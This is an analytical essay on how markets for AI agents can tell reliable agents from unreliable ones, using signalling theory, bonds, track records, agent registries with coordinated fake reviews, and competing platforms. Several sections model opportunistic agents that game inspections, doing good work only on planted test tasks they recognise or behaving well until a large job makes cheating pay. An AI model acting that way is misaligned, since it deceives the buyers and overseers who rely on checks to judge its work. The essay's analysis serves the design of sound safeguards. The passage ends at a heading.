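Michael Bacharach and Diego Gambetta worked out a general theory of this problem in their chapter *Trust in Signs* (2001). Trustworthiness depends on traits that others can't see, such as honesty, so people rely on signs, which are visible features they believe go along with those traits. A *mimic* lacks the trait but displays the sign to make others think it has the trait. Hiding a telltale sign of untrustworthiness also counts as mimicry. In *Trust in Society*, the volume that contains the chapter, Cook describes the chapter's central concern as the "secondary problem of trust", which is whether to trust the signs themselves.

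A buyer cares about an agent's true failure rate. The detected failure rate is only a sign of it, and the previous section's argument worked because it assumed the two were equal.

*Streetwise* (Gambetta and Hamill, 2005) applies the theory to taxi drivers in Belfast and New York, who must decide quickly whether a stranger is a customer or a robber posing as one. Its "can" and "cannot" conditions for a sign that perfectly separates the two are essentially Mittal's two conditions for a credential. Genuine customers can usually give some sign, so the difficulty lies in finding one that impostors would lose too much by giving, as a poisoner would by drinking from the cup he has poisoned.

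Some signs are harder to fake than others. A person's face is almost impossible to copy. Gambetta and Hamill use the term *cues* for signs that are effortless for people who have a trait and difficult for people who don't. For example, a driver can easily see that a customer is a middle-aged woman, but a young man would have to work hard to pass as one. Several signs together are also harder to fake than one. Gambetta and Hamill therefore expected drivers to ignore a smile or a cross on a necklace and to look instead for a familiar face, a physical disability, or the sort of building the customer has just left.

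AI agents have few signs of this kind. A cryptographic signature is probably the closest equivalent to a face, but it only identifies an agent and doesn't show that it is reliable. An agent's manner is a poor cue because the operator can script it.

Most signs that people use are imperfect but still informative, because a few mimics find them worth displaying but most people who display them are genuine. Gambetta and Hamill call this outcome *semi-sorting*, and the guaranteed contract with a bond of 10 was an example when only some of the unreliable agents imitated. They add that a sign has to be more reliable where villains are more common, and the same is true of the contract. When half of all agents are unreliable, the contract can survive if one in four of the unreliable ones imitates, but when 80% are unreliable, it can survive only if no more than one in sixteen does.

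### Why neither honest agents nor mimics disappear

Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, explains why honesty can survive among self-interested people, even though mimics who profit from honest types' good name might be expected to multiply until nobody believes the sign of honesty. A blush that gives away a lie is embarrassing at the time, but someone known to blush when lying has a great advantage in dealings that require trust. In Frank's model, tastes can develop because they solve problems like this, in which people do better if they can bind themselves to act in ways that will later seem unattractive.

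Mimics are more common when they cost more to detect. *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, a teaching summary of Frank's argument, describes an imaginary world in which every cheat is born with a letter D on the forehead. Cheats could then deal only with one another, and they would die out. In practice, people have to spend time and money to find out whom they are dealing with, so they don't always check, and some cheats get through.

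The same balance can arise in the market for agents. Suppose the platform has promised 9.5 to any agent that posts a bond of 10. It can spend 0.25 to inspect an agent and learn its true failure rate, and it pays only 7 if the inspection shows that the agent is unreliable. Each unreliable agent it doesn't inspect therefore costs it an extra 2.5. If a share *m* of the agents under the guarantee are imitators, meaning unreliable agents that posted the bond, skipping an inspection costs 2.5*m* on average, which is more than 0.25 only when *m* is above 10%. When imitators are rarer than that, the platform stops inspecting and imitation is profitable. When they are more common, the platform inspects everyone and imitators do worse than they would under the plain contract. The share of imitators therefore settles at 10%. If an inspection cost 0.5, it would settle at 20%.

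The imitators' profits don't appear in that calculation, but they determine how often the platform has to inspect. If 7% of an imitator's tasks are found to have failed, it loses 0.7 per task to the bond, and imitating stops being profitable when the platform inspects 72% of the time. If the imitator lowers that failure rate to 5%, the platform has to inspect 80% of the time, but imitators still make up 10% of the pool. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) finds the same thing in a game between mimics and the targets trying to catch them. The amount of mimicry depends on how much the targets care about catching mimics, and the mimics' preferences don't affect it. If detection is moderately accurate, mimicry can be quite rare even when the stakes are very high.

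The balance also means that a market with no imitators is unlikely to stay that way. Friedman, in *The Rational Bully*, gives the example of employers who pay more for honest workers. If everyone were honest, employers would stop checking, and a moderately good liar could collect both the higher pay and the proceeds of dishonesty.

This conclusion is weaker than "imitation defeats the menu" because reliable agents can remain in the market alongside imitators. The platform still loses an average of 0.25 per task to inspections or imitators. The conclusion assumes that an inspection measures the true failure rate. If imitators can fool the inspection too, nothing stops their share from rising.

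### Job applications before and after ChatGPT

Generative AI has already made one useful sign easy to produce. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied written applications on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for short online jobs. An applicant names a price and writes a short proposal. Writing a proposal that engaged with the details of the job took some effort, so employers could take it as a sign that the applicant was able and interested.

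Galdin and Silbert collected about 2.7 million applications to 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and split them at ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They had a language model score how closely each proposal fitted the job, using nine questions such as whether the applicant had clearly read the details. They lowered the score if the applicant had pasted nearly the same text into another application. They measured effort as the time between an applicant first opening the job post and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT's release.

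Before ChatGPT, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved the applicant's chance of being hired as much as lowering the price by $26. (Prices ranged from $30 to $250.) Tailoring was useful to employers because it reflected effort, and applicants who put in more effort were more likely to complete the job successfully. Afterwards, employers became much less willing to pay for tailoring, and it no longer predicted whether the applicant would complete the job successfully. In April 2023, Freelancer.com introduced its own tool for writing proposals. Among proposals written with it, the more tailored ones tended to come from applicants who had spent less time on them.

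In Galdin and Silbert's model, able workers tailor their proposals more because tailoring takes them less effort than it takes weaker workers. Once a language model can write a tailored proposal for anybody, tailoring takes almost no effort for either group, so the single-crossing condition from the previous section no longer holds.

Galdin and Silbert then estimated how much this could matter by fitting their model to data from before ChatGPT and simulating the same market without proposals. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. One reason is that everything else employers could see about an applicant, including reputation on the site, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. Another is that more able workers tended to ask for more money, so they were at a disadvantage when employers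 compared only prices.

The simulated market as a whole lost much less than its best workers did. Wages fell by 5% and the total gain to workers and employers fell by 1%, while employers gained very slightly because they paid less for the weaker workers they hired. As in the market for lemons, much of the harm fell on good sellers who could no longer show that they were good. The simulation assumes that proposals carry no information, so these figures don't measure what happened on Freelancer.com after 2022.

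The study is strong evidence about written claims but weaker evidence about bonds, because an applicant who sends a misleading proposal puts no money at risk. It also shows how little warning a market may get, since proposals had helped employers choose for years but stopped predicting good work less than two years after ChatGPT appeared.

Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Generative AI and Information Asymmetry*, expect AI to have the opposite effect. In their model, AI produces signals about how able agents are and how hard they work, and contracts separate the types more fully as those signals become more precise. The basic version assumes that agents cannot manipulate the signals. A later version drops that assumption and adds a cost of manipulation, a chance of detection and a fine. The contracts then work only if manipulation costs enough, so Zhang and Zhang disagree with the sceptics mostly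 about how much imitation costs.

### When copying is real improvement

An agent that copies a reliable one may become more reliable. It might start running the same checks on its answers, or pay for the better model and use it on every task. Its found failure rate would fall, as it does under false imitation, but so would its true failure rate.

The platform observes the same thing either way. Suppose again that unreliable agents are found to fail 7% of the time and the guaranteed contract carries a bond of 20.

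| | No imitation | False imitation | Real improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 30% | 30% | 7% |
| Found failure rate | 30% | 7% | 7% |
| Worth of the agent's work | 7 | 7 | 9.3 |
| Agent's gain from taking the guarantee (before the cost of copying) | −3.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Buyers' loss per task if half the pool copies | – | 1.25 | 0.1 |

The menu stops separating reliable from unreliable agents in both of the last two columns. When the unreliable agents have really improved, this hardly matters, because the two types perform almost equally well. The reliable agents would still stay even if buyers paid every agent the average, 9.4. If a platform kept enlarging the bond to separate agents that succeed 95% of the time from those that succeed 93% of the time, it would drive away good agents to save buyers 0.1 per task.

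A platform therefore shouldn't judge its menu by whether agents choose different contracts. If more agents start taking the guarantee, that could mean more of them are reliable or that more unreliable agents are escaping detection. To find out which, the platform has to compare the failures it detects with an independent measure of how many actually occur.

Opportunistic agents choose between the two kinds of copying, and the menu affects their choice. Suppose an agent can succeed 95% of the time by paying 1 more per task for the better model. With a bond of 20, it nets an average of 7.5 under the guarantee if it uses that model on every task, which is more than the 7 it earns under the plain contract. But it nets about 8 if it uses the better model only on the planted tasks it recognises, so it will imitate. If it could no longer recognise the planted tasks, it would earn more by doing good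 work.

### Agents that copy one another

Reliable agents copy too. Gambetta and Hamill expected that genuine taxi customers would sometimes borrow an impostor's tricks, such as covering a tattoo, so that a driver would at least stop and talk to them. If checks reward a certain format or a confident tone, a reliable agent may have to adopt it to get hired, even if doing so makes its work worse.

*Context-based Imitation and the Evolution of Behavioral Rules* (Urbano Arellano and Wang, 2023) shows how copying the most successful agents can spread a bad habit. In its model, which is general and not about AI, each agent has a rule that covers every kind of problem it meets. An agent compares its result with that of another agent that faced the same kind of problem. If the other did better, the agent may copy the other's whole rule and use it for every kind of problem. Everyone ends up with the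 same rule only if that rule beats each rival on most of the problems that come up. If no rule does, the population can keep changing rules forever.

The margin by which one rule beats another makes no difference in this process. Suppose 60% of contract reviews are routine and 40% involve unusual clauses. One rule succeeds on 97% of routine reviews and 90% of unusual ones, or about 94% overall. Another succeeds on 99% of routine reviews but only 50% of unusual ones, or about 79% overall. The second rule does better on routine reviews, which are more common, so agents copy it until all of them use it. If the platform checks only routine reviews, it will see success rise from 97% to 99% while overall success falls from about 94% to 79%.

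A menu can't help here because it separates agents that differ, and these agents have become alike. They may not have deceived anyone, since each adopted a method that seemed to work better.

Agents that make the same mistakes are also bad at checking one another. Suppose an unreliable agent fails on 30 tasks in every 100, and the platform has a second agent review its work. If the second agent would make the same mistake on 23 of those 30, it approves them and objects to the other 7. The platform then records a failure rate of 7%, the same as in the example of false imitation, although the unreliable agent hasn't tried to fool anybody. Hiring more reviewers that make the same mistakes won't catch the other 23 failures.

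### Making imitation expensive

Defenders of menus can reply, in line with Mittal's second theorem, that imitation defeats a menu only if it takes few resources, because an agent that can imitate may otherwise choose not to.

A good way to make imitation harder is to stop agents from knowing when the platform is checking. An agent that recognises the planted tasks can save its good work for them, but one that doesn't has to do good work on everything, and then it is no longer imitating. A reliable agent passes a surprise check without doing anything extra, which makes passing one a cue in Gambetta and Hamill's sense.

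The checks don't have to be perfectly disguised. In the example with a bond of 20, an opportunistic agent that takes the guarantee and uses the cheap model averages 3.5 if it recognises none of the planted tasks. Each additional 10% it recognises raises that average by 0.49. It has to recognise about 82% of them before imitation pays better than good work, which earns 7.5. With a bond of 10, the threshold is about 63%. A larger bond therefore lets the checks be easier to recognise, but it also costs reliable agents more.

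If one task in ten is planted, the platform pays 9.5 for a useless answer for every nine genuine tasks, or about 1.06 per genuine task. That is more than the 1 per task that the market wasted when reliable agents left. The platform could plant fewer tasks, but then it would have to charge more for each failure, and it already charges 200 on a job worth 10.

Picking genuine tasks at random after the agent has delivered the work, and examining those closely, would often work better. The agent can't treat these tasks differently because nobody has chosen them when it does the work. It can still guess which kinds of failure an examiner would miss, so the examiner has to be able to recognise a wrong answer. A surprise examination by an agent with the same blind spots would still miss those 23 failures in every 30.

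Surprise checks also do little against an agent that works well for a long time and waits for a job valuable enough to be worth cheating on. Until then its failure rate really is low, so there is no imitation for a check to find.

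## The case for track records and lasting identities

Supporters of track records think menus of contracts rely too heavily on a single choice. An unreliable agent that can pass the checks picks the guaranteed contract just as a reliable one would, so the buyer learns little from the choice. A long history of good work is harder to produce. It also gives an opportunistic agent something to lose, which may deter the patient cheat that surprise checks miss.

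In the running example, when one unreliable agent in four imitates the reliable ones, 80% of the agents that take the guarantee are reliable. A buyer can learn more than that from a fairly short track record. Reliable agents succeed 95% of the time and unreliable ones 70%, so each success multiplies the odds that an agent is reliable by about 1.36, and each failure divides them by 6. If the odds start even, ten successes in a row raise the probability that the agent is reliable to more than 95%, and a record of 19 successes and one failure raises it to 98%.

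The buyer can also combine an agent's choice of contract with its track record. If the choice of contract has already raised the probability that the agent is reliable to 80%, six successes raise it above 95%. These figures assume that the record shows the agent's actual failures, but an agent that hides failures from the checks also keeps them out of its record.

### What an agent loses by cheating

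Suppose buyers pay 9.5 per task to agents with a good name and 7 to everyone else, a premium of 2.5. After each task there is a 5% chance that the agent's trade ends anyway, perhaps because its customers no longer need it. The next premium is therefore worth 95% of 2.5 to the agent today, and each later premium is worth 95% of the one before it. Economists call the 0.95 a *discount factor*. The future premiums are worth 2.5 × 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 47.5, in total.

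Now suppose the agent is handling a client's payment and could keep 20 of it. If the theft would cost the agent its premium for good, it loses 47.5 to gain 20, so it stays honest. In general, an agent resists a one-time gain *G* if

*G* ≤ *D* × *δ* ÷ (1 − *δ*)

where *D* is the premium and *δ* the discount factor. Buyers also have to find out about the theft. If the chance of that is below 42%, the expected loss is less than 20 and the agent steals.

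Theft becomes profitable if the thief can return under another name and regain the premium after five tasks. It then loses only five premiums, worth about 10.7, so a theft of 20 leaves it 9.3 ahead. Buyers would have to withhold the premium from new names for at least eleven tasks to make that theft unprofitable.

### Good behaviour while the stakes are small

Even with permanent names, a good record may not show which agents are honest. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, studied a chain store that faces a series of possible competitors. Fighting a competitor hurts the store more than sharing the market with it, but fighting early might deter later competitors. If everyone knows the store loses more by fighting, early fights deter no one, because the store has no reason to fight the last competitor, therefore none to fight the second-last, and so on back to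 the first.

The result changes if competitors see even a small chance that the store enjoys fighting. An ordinary store will then fight as though it did, until few competitors remain. In a worked example where competitors put that chance at 10%, the store is certain to fight any challenger until the last four, when it may begin to give in. If they put the chance at one in a thousand, the same formula shows that it may begin to give in at the last ten.

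A few honest agents can be enough to make opportunists behave well for a long time, which benefits buyers. But buyers learn nothing about an agent's honesty during that time. In Kreps and Wilson's model, a fight in the early rounds doesn't change competitors' beliefs, since both kinds of store would have fought. The earlier calculation, in which buyers learn quickly, applies only to low-skill agents, which can't avoid failing.

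Joel Sobel reached a similar conclusion in 1985 about an informant who may be a friend or an enemy. The enemy builds credibility by giving accurate information until the stakes are high enough to make lying worthwhile. Likewise, an opportunistic agent with a good reputation will refuse to steal 20 or even 40, but will steal 48. A buyer therefore learns little from a perfect record on small jobs about what the agent would do with a large one.

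### Why newcomers have to pay dues

When people can easily change their names, honest newcomers suffer. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a large population whose members meet in random pairs and can each gain by cheating the other. Some members leave each round and others replace them. Everyone can see the full history of every name.

If names are permanent, nearly everyone cooperates, because members refuse to cooperate with anyone who has just cheated. But a cheat can return in the next round as a newcomer if new names are free. Members could deter cheating without singling out newcomers by all refusing to cooperate once anyone cheats. In a large population, however, somebody will soon make a mistake or cause trouble for fun, and cooperation will collapse.

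Requiring dues from newcomers does work. Veterans cheat newcomers some of the time, and newcomers accept it because they will be veterans later. A veteran then keeps its name because a new one would make it a newcomer again. In practice, dues might mean lower prices for new sellers on eBay, and collectors who traded cards online expected the person without a reputation to send theirs first.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no arrangement does substantially better in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes. Veterans must do better than newcomers by enough to make an old name worth keeping, and transferring value from newcomers to veterans creates that gap with the least waste. Starting newcomers on small jobs wastes more, because nobody gains what the newcomers give up. The loss in the model is modest, at about half the value of one cooperative meeting for members who stay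 a long time.

Dues can do more damage in the market for agents, because reliable agents can earn 8.5 elsewhere. Suppose a newcomer must work for 7 until it has completed eleven tasks, the number needed to deter a theft of 20. A reliable agent earns 1.5 less on each of those tasks than it could elsewhere, then 1 more on each later task. Allowing for the chance that trade ends, the dues cost it 12.9 and the later gains are worth only 11.4, so it stays out. It would accept nine tasks at most, which deters thefts only up to about 17.6, so no length of dues can both deter a theft of 20 and attract reliable newcomers. Unreliable agents would still join at 7, because they can get only 6 elsewhere.

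### When a better reputation makes cheating more tempting

The calculation of 47.5 held the premium and the possible theft fixed, but a better reputation usually brings in more business, which raises both. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent whose reputation has a level (how good its reviews are) and a maturity (how much evidence is behind them). Both attract business. In each period the agent either works honestly for a fee, choosing how much to spend on quality, or steals a share of the money it is handling and restarts with a worse reputation.

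A better reputation never makes the agent worse off, but it may make the agent less trustworthy. When reputations change slowly and agents post no stake, cheating becomes more tempting as reputation grows if

*θ* > *f* ÷ (1 − *β*)

where *θ* is the share of the money the agent could take, *f* is its fee as a share of the same money, and *β* is its discount factor. The right-hand side is the total value of earning the fee in this period and every later one. In their simulations, Gatta and colleagues mostly use a *θ* of 70% and a fee of 6%. With a discount factor of 0.9, the future fees are worth 60% of the money, less than the agent could take at once, so each improvement in its reputation adds to the temptation. With a discount factor of 0.95 they are worth 120%, and a better reputation makes the agent more reluctant to cheat.

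The condition indicates whether temptation rises or falls, but not whether the agent gives in. It is less reliable when reputations change quickly. In the simulations, temptation then rises over part of the range and falls over another.

How much of an agent's record survives a theft also matters. If a marketplace simply adds a bad review to the average, an agent with 200 perfect scores that then gets a zero still averages 99.5 out of 100. An old name that keeps its customers after a theft can be a bigger problem than new names that are easy to create. Gatta and colleagues find that agents generally cheat in fewer situations if misconduct forces them to start again from nothing.

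### Changing or copying the agent behind a name

An operator can easily replace the model behind a software agent while keeping the agent's name. Suppose an agent has succeeded on 190 of its 200 tasks, or 95%, and its operator switches to a cheaper model that fails 30% of the time. On average, the agent's lifetime success rate takes another 50 tasks to fall to 90%. If the cheaper model saves one dollar per task, the operator has saved 50 dollars by then.

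A marketplace could instead publish the success rate over the last 20 tasks, of which the cheaper model should fail about six. But a short window is noisier, and old failures drop out of it sooner. The operator may also have switched innocently, because its supplier withdrew the old model, or may have switched to a better model, whose reliability the old record understates. Attaching a model version to each result would help, if someone other than the operator could confirm the version.

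Copying an agent also raises the question of what happens to its past. In *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, Gurney and Morstatter (2026) simulated copying planning software under three sets of rules. Under the first, each copy was a new supplier with its own account. Under the second, the original owner licensed the copied skill to temporary workers that had no accounts. Under the third, each copy was a successor that inherited the original's standing commitment but not its balance or later history, and the two shared responsibility for each task.

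The copies did the same work in the same time under all three sets of rules. The rules changed who owed the work, who owned the copy and who got paid. Every task succeeded, so the simulation doesn't show what happens when a shared duty fails. It also didn't test incentives. Gurney and Morstatter leave open when a copy should inherit the original's liabilities and reputation.

The running example suggests part of an answer. Suppose one owner runs ten copies of an agent, each earning the premium, and an agent without an inherited record needs five tasks to regain the premium. Then one copy steals 20.

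| What copies inherit | What the owner loses |
|---|---|
| Neither record nor liability | 10.7, while a replacement earns back the premium |
| Record but not liability | Almost nothing, since a fresh copy earns the full premium at once |
| Both record and liability | 107, since all ten copies lose the premium for five tasks |

The middle rule is the most dangerous, because it gives the owner an unlimited supply of good names. Sharing liability deters a single theft, but it would not stop the owner from having all ten copies steal at once, for a gain of 200.

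Shared liability is also hard on people who bought a copy, since they can't control what the other owners do. It may be better to treat skill and honesty separately. A faithful copy should do the work as well as the original, so the original's record is good evidence of the copy's skill. But whether the copy cheats depends largely on who operates it, and the record is not evidence about a new operator.

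### What agent registries record

Some registries already give agents public names and records. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for registries on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single company needs to run. It has been live on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026. Its identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a description of its services, and its reputation registry stores reviews. A third registry is meant to hold independent checks of agents' work.

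Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and review on the blockchains Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026. They found more than 173,000 registered agents, but most were placeholders. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description that listed at least one service. Nobody had yet launched the registry for independent checks on any of the three blockchains.

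A name in the registry is a token that its owner can transfer, and the owner can also replace the description it points to. Reviews are attached to the agent's number, so a new operator or a different program can inherit a good record. Transfers can also be useful. Friedman and Resnick cite work by Steven Tadelis in which being able to sell a name gives its owner a reason to protect its reputation for as long as they own it. But they also cite his finding that skilled sellers may pass names on to less skilled ones, which makes the names less informative.

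One owner can hold many names. On Ethereum, the top 1% of wallets (accounts on the blockchain) owned 58.5% of the agents. Some of this concentration is harmless, because platforms register agents for their users. An account linked to one platform, Nookplot, received 6,975 names on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses.

The reviews are in worse shape.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
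|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviews with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of posting a review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The registry forbids owners from reviewing their own agents, but an owner can open another wallet and post a review from it. On each blockchain, one perfect review would raise the typical rated agent's average above 90 out of 100.

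Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose wallets got their first money from a common source. This suggests the reviewers are connected but doesn't prove it, because unrelated people can share a source of funds. In the largest groups, though, reviewers also gave the same scores and labels to one agent after another. Among agents that also had other reviews, the flagged reviews raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

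The standard's specification warns that fake reviewers can distort a simple average, and it leaves buyers to decide which reviewers to count. Other services are meant to help them judge, but Xiong and colleagues found that these don't exist yet. The median agent on Base had received only about $0.70 in payments, but that is 259 times the cost of a fake review. The study did not establish whether any buyer lost money because of a fake review.

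Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each review to a verifiable payment or task and limiting the influence of reviewers who share a source of funds. *AgentValve* (2026) notes that a public score doesn't limit how much a buyer can lose by trusting it. It describes networks in which agents limit how far they trust one another, so fake agents can't raise the total that honest agents will risk on them by vouching for each other.

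### Tying a name to someone who can't replace it

Another approach is to make the operator identifiable. Fisher and McCormack (2026), in *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce*, argue that every agent should be traceable to a person or organisation that a court could hold responsible. They run Integra Ledger and the American Arbitration Association, so they have a stake in the legal arrangements they recommend. They compare an agent to a hospital doctor. The hospital is legally accountable, but patients still choose a doctor by individual reputation.

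Payment companies may be the first to give agents lasting identities, because banks already check who their customers are. In October 2025, Visa and Mastercard both introduced systems for payments by agents, according to Fisher and McCormack. The large cloud companies have also built identity systems for agents, but these don't share a standard.

Traders can be held accountable without making their identities public. Friedman and Resnick propose *once-in-a-lifetime identifiers*, where an intermediary checks each applicant's identity and certifies only one pseudonym per person in each market. The intermediary can do this without seeing the pseudonym, much as someone can sign a letter through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. Buyers can trust newcomers from the start because they know the holder can't return under a second certified name. For AI agents, the certificate would have to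 go to the operator, because a program can make unlimited copies of itself.

### Letting a newcomer post a bond instead

A menu could let honest newcomers who can't get such a certificate, or don't want one, post an entry bond instead. Suppose the bond is slightly more than 20, and the platform returns it when the agent leaves the market unless the agent has stolen from a client. A theft of 20 no longer pays, so buyers can offer the newcomer 9.5 from its first task. The bond costs an honest newcomer only what the money could have earned elsewhere, whereas eleven tasks of dues would have cost it about 21.6 in lost premiums.

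Returning the bond once the agent has a good record would undo the deterrent. The agent could steal 20, take a new name, post another refundable bond and immediately earn 9.5 again. An old name isn't worth much if newcomers can gain trust by posting a refundable bond. Any agent in a position to steal 20 must therefore have either a bond in place or a name it can't replace.

A bond also shuts out newcomers that can't afford it. Friedman and Resnick make a similar point about entry fees, which can exclude poor members yet be too small to deter rich ones from cheating. A platform could avoid this by holding back a newcomer's premium. After nine tasks it would hold 22.5, enough to serve as the bond. Until then it should give the agent only jobs where there is little to steal. The withheld money acts as dues that an honest agent eventually gets back.

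(A fee does have one advantage over a bond, as Friedman and Resnick note. Nobody has to decide whether the agent has misbehaved.)

In Gatta and colleagues' model, each agent posts a bond proportional to the business it handles. Raising the bond never leads an honest agent to choose higher quality and can lead it to choose lower. Tying up money makes extra business less profitable, so the agent has less reason to invest in the reputation that attracts it. They recommend the smallest bond that prevents cheating.

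The entry bond described so far deters theft but doesn't keep out low-skill agents. The platform can keep them out by tying the bond to a track record. Suppose it holds a bond of 60 while an agent completes 20 tasks, and keeps the bond if four or more fail. A reliable agent has a 1.6% chance of losing it, and a low-skill agent an 89% chance. The low-skill agent would collect 50 in premiums but lose an average of about 54, so it declines. The reliable agent loses an average of about 0.05 per task, compared with 0.42 under the smallest workable bond on single tasks, because twenty results distinguish bad luck from low skill much better than one does.

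Opportunistic agents can exploit that tolerance. If an otherwise reliable agent deliberately botches one of the 20 tasks, its chance of losing the bond rises from 1.6% to about 6.7%, which costs it 3 on average. With a bond of 10 on every task, botching that task would cost it 9.5 on average.

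## The case for rules that bind every participant

The arguments so far have mostly assumed a single platform that writes the contracts, holds the bonds and keeps the records. An open market has no such platform, because anyone can start a registry or marketplace with its own terms, and agents can move to whichever one suits them. Supporters of binding rules expect rival platforms to undercut one another's menus of contracts, including menus that would work well without competition. They also point out that a buyer and an agent have no reason to write a contract that protects anyone else.

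Markets already rest on rules that nobody can opt out of. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that voluntary trade relies on property, contract and agency law, which lawmakers designed for people. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, write that no single actor controls how closely the agents' economy is tied to the human one. Controlling this would require solving a collective action problem, so they expect a closely connected agent economy to emerge by accident.

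Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, give a small example of why a rule might have to bind. Two firms each choose an agent to bargain for them. Either can use an expensive model or a cheap one, and the second firm can add a tool that looks up market prices and wins it a larger share. Left alone, both use cheap models, the second adds the tool, and each gets 3.90. Both would prefer expensive models and no tool, which would give them 3.91 and 4.23, but each would then gain by switching. If the platform bans the tool, the firms get 4.62 and 3.85. Total welfare rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second firm loses 0.05, so it would not accept the ban voluntarily unless someone compensated it. (The payoffs are invented.)

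### How rival menus undercut one another

Rothschild and Stiglitz's objection to competing insurers also applies to competing platforms. Suppose several platforms pay agents for their work, resell it for what it is worth and, as before, destroy forfeited bonds.

Under the cheapest separating menu, whose bond is just above 8.33, a reliable agent averages about 9.08 and the platform breaks even on both contracts.

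A rival could offer every agent the same contract, with no bond. If a share *s* of agents is reliable, all agents' work is worth 7 + 2.5*s* per task on average, which is more than 9.08 when *s* is above 5/6, or about 83%. At 90%, the average is 9.25, so the rival can offer 9.2, attract every agent, and make 0.05 per task.

A second rival can then take the reliable agents by offering 9.4 with a bond of 2. Reliable agents move because they average 9.3 under this contract, while unreliable agents stay because they would average only 8.8.

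| | Reliable agent's average earnings | Unreliable agent's average earnings | Platform's profit per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original menu | 9.08 | 7 | 0 |
| First rival: 9.2, no bond | 9.2 | 9.2 | 0.05 from all agents, −2.2 from unreliable ones alone |
| Second rival: 9.4, bond of 2 | 9.3 | 8.8 | 0.1 from reliable agents alone, −0.15 from all agents |

The first rival now pays 9.2 for work worth 7, so it withdraws. Its unreliable agents move to the second rival, which starts to lose money too. Once the second rival withdraws, the original menu can return and the cycle can start again. When more than 5/6 of agents are reliable, a newcomer can always profit by undercutting whatever contracts are on offer. Below that share, the original menu is safe, because no common contract can pay reliable agents as much as the menu does.

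The menu is therefore unstable only where buyers need it least. If 90% of agents are reliable, a buyer who can't tell them apart still gets work worth 9.25 on average. In the market with equal numbers of each type, undercutting doesn't threaten the menu.

The problem also disappears if the buyer receives the bond and agents care only about their average earnings. Under the earlier contract that charges 10 and refunds 10 for failed work, a reliable agent gets the full 9.5. A common contract can't match that while any unreliable agents remain in the pool, so no rival can lure reliable agents away. (This assumes that buyers don't falsely claim that good work failed.)

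The instability returns when operators dislike risk. If a reliable agent's operator would give up 0.3 per task to avoid the uncertainty, the refund contract is worth only 9.2 to that operator, and a common contract can attract it when *s* is above 88%. The customers in Rothschild and Stiglitz's model wanted insurance because they disliked risk. An operator whose agent completes thousands of tasks a month can treat refunds as a predictable expense, but one whose agent completes fifty may not be able to.

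### Repairs, and an argument for compulsion

Several economists questioned whether rivals would make such short-sighted offers. Charles Wilson (1977) assumed that firms foresee which of their competitors' contracts will disappear. In the 90% market, the second rival would realise that its offer would drive out the first and that it would itself be left with everyone's unreliable agents. It would therefore not make the offer, and the common contract would survive at a price of 9.25.

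John Riley (1979) assumed instead that firms foresee which new contracts their competitors will add. The first rival would then expect another firm to hire away its reliable agents, leaving it paying 9.2 for work worth 7. So it would never offer the common contract, and the separating menu would survive.

The two repairs predict opposite outcomes in the same market. Under Wilson's, all agents earn 9.25 and buyers can't tell reliable agents from unreliable ones. Under Riley's, reliable agents earn 9.08, unreliable ones earn 7, and buyers can tell them apart. Wilson's result assumes that platforms withdraw contracts that lose money, while Riley's assumes that they add new contracts before the first rival can withdraw its own. A software platform could do either within minutes, so neither assumption clearly fits better.

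In models by Hajime Miyazaki (1977) and Michael Spence (1978), a firm can lose money on one contract and recover it on another. Suppose a platform in the 90% market raises the plain price from 7 to 8 and pays for this by lowering the guaranteed price from 9.5 to about 9.39. Unreliable agents, who now earn 1 more per task, have less reason to pose as reliable, so the bond can fall from 8.33 to about 4.63. Reliable agents receive 0.11 less per task but lose 0.19 less in forfeited bonds, so their average earnings rise to 9.16.

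In this example, raising the subsidy further helps reliable agents until the bond reaches zero and every agent earns 9.25. The cost to reliable agents equals the saving when 5/6 of agents are reliable, and exceeds it when fewer are. If 70% are reliable, raising the plain price by 1 costs each reliable agent 0.43 per task and saves it only 0.24.

A platform that pays the subsidy is vulnerable to rivals that don't. A rival could offer 9.45 with a bond of 5, which would give reliable agents 9.2 without attracting unreliable agents away from the subsidised 8. The first platform would then lose the reliable agents that fund the subsidy. A rule that made every platform contribute would prevent this.

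Economists have made the same argument for compulsory insurance. Wilson, and later Bev Dahlby in *Adverse Selection and Pareto Improvements through Compulsory Insurance* (1981), showed that requiring everyone to buy basic cover at a common price can benefit both high-risk and low-risk customers. Low-risk customers subsidise the basic cover, but they can buy more private cover on top because high-risk customers have less reason to imitate them.

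The argument holds only if low-risk customers, or reliable agents, are common enough, the regulator knows that they are, and the types are fixed. If a reliable agent's operator can save 1 per task by switching to a cheap model that fails 30% of the time, switching is profitable at a common price of 9.25. As more operators switch, average quality and the common price both fall. A partial subsidy does less damage. With the plain price at 8, a reliable agent still earns 1.16 more than an unreliable one, so switching doesn't pay.

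### Harm to people outside the contract

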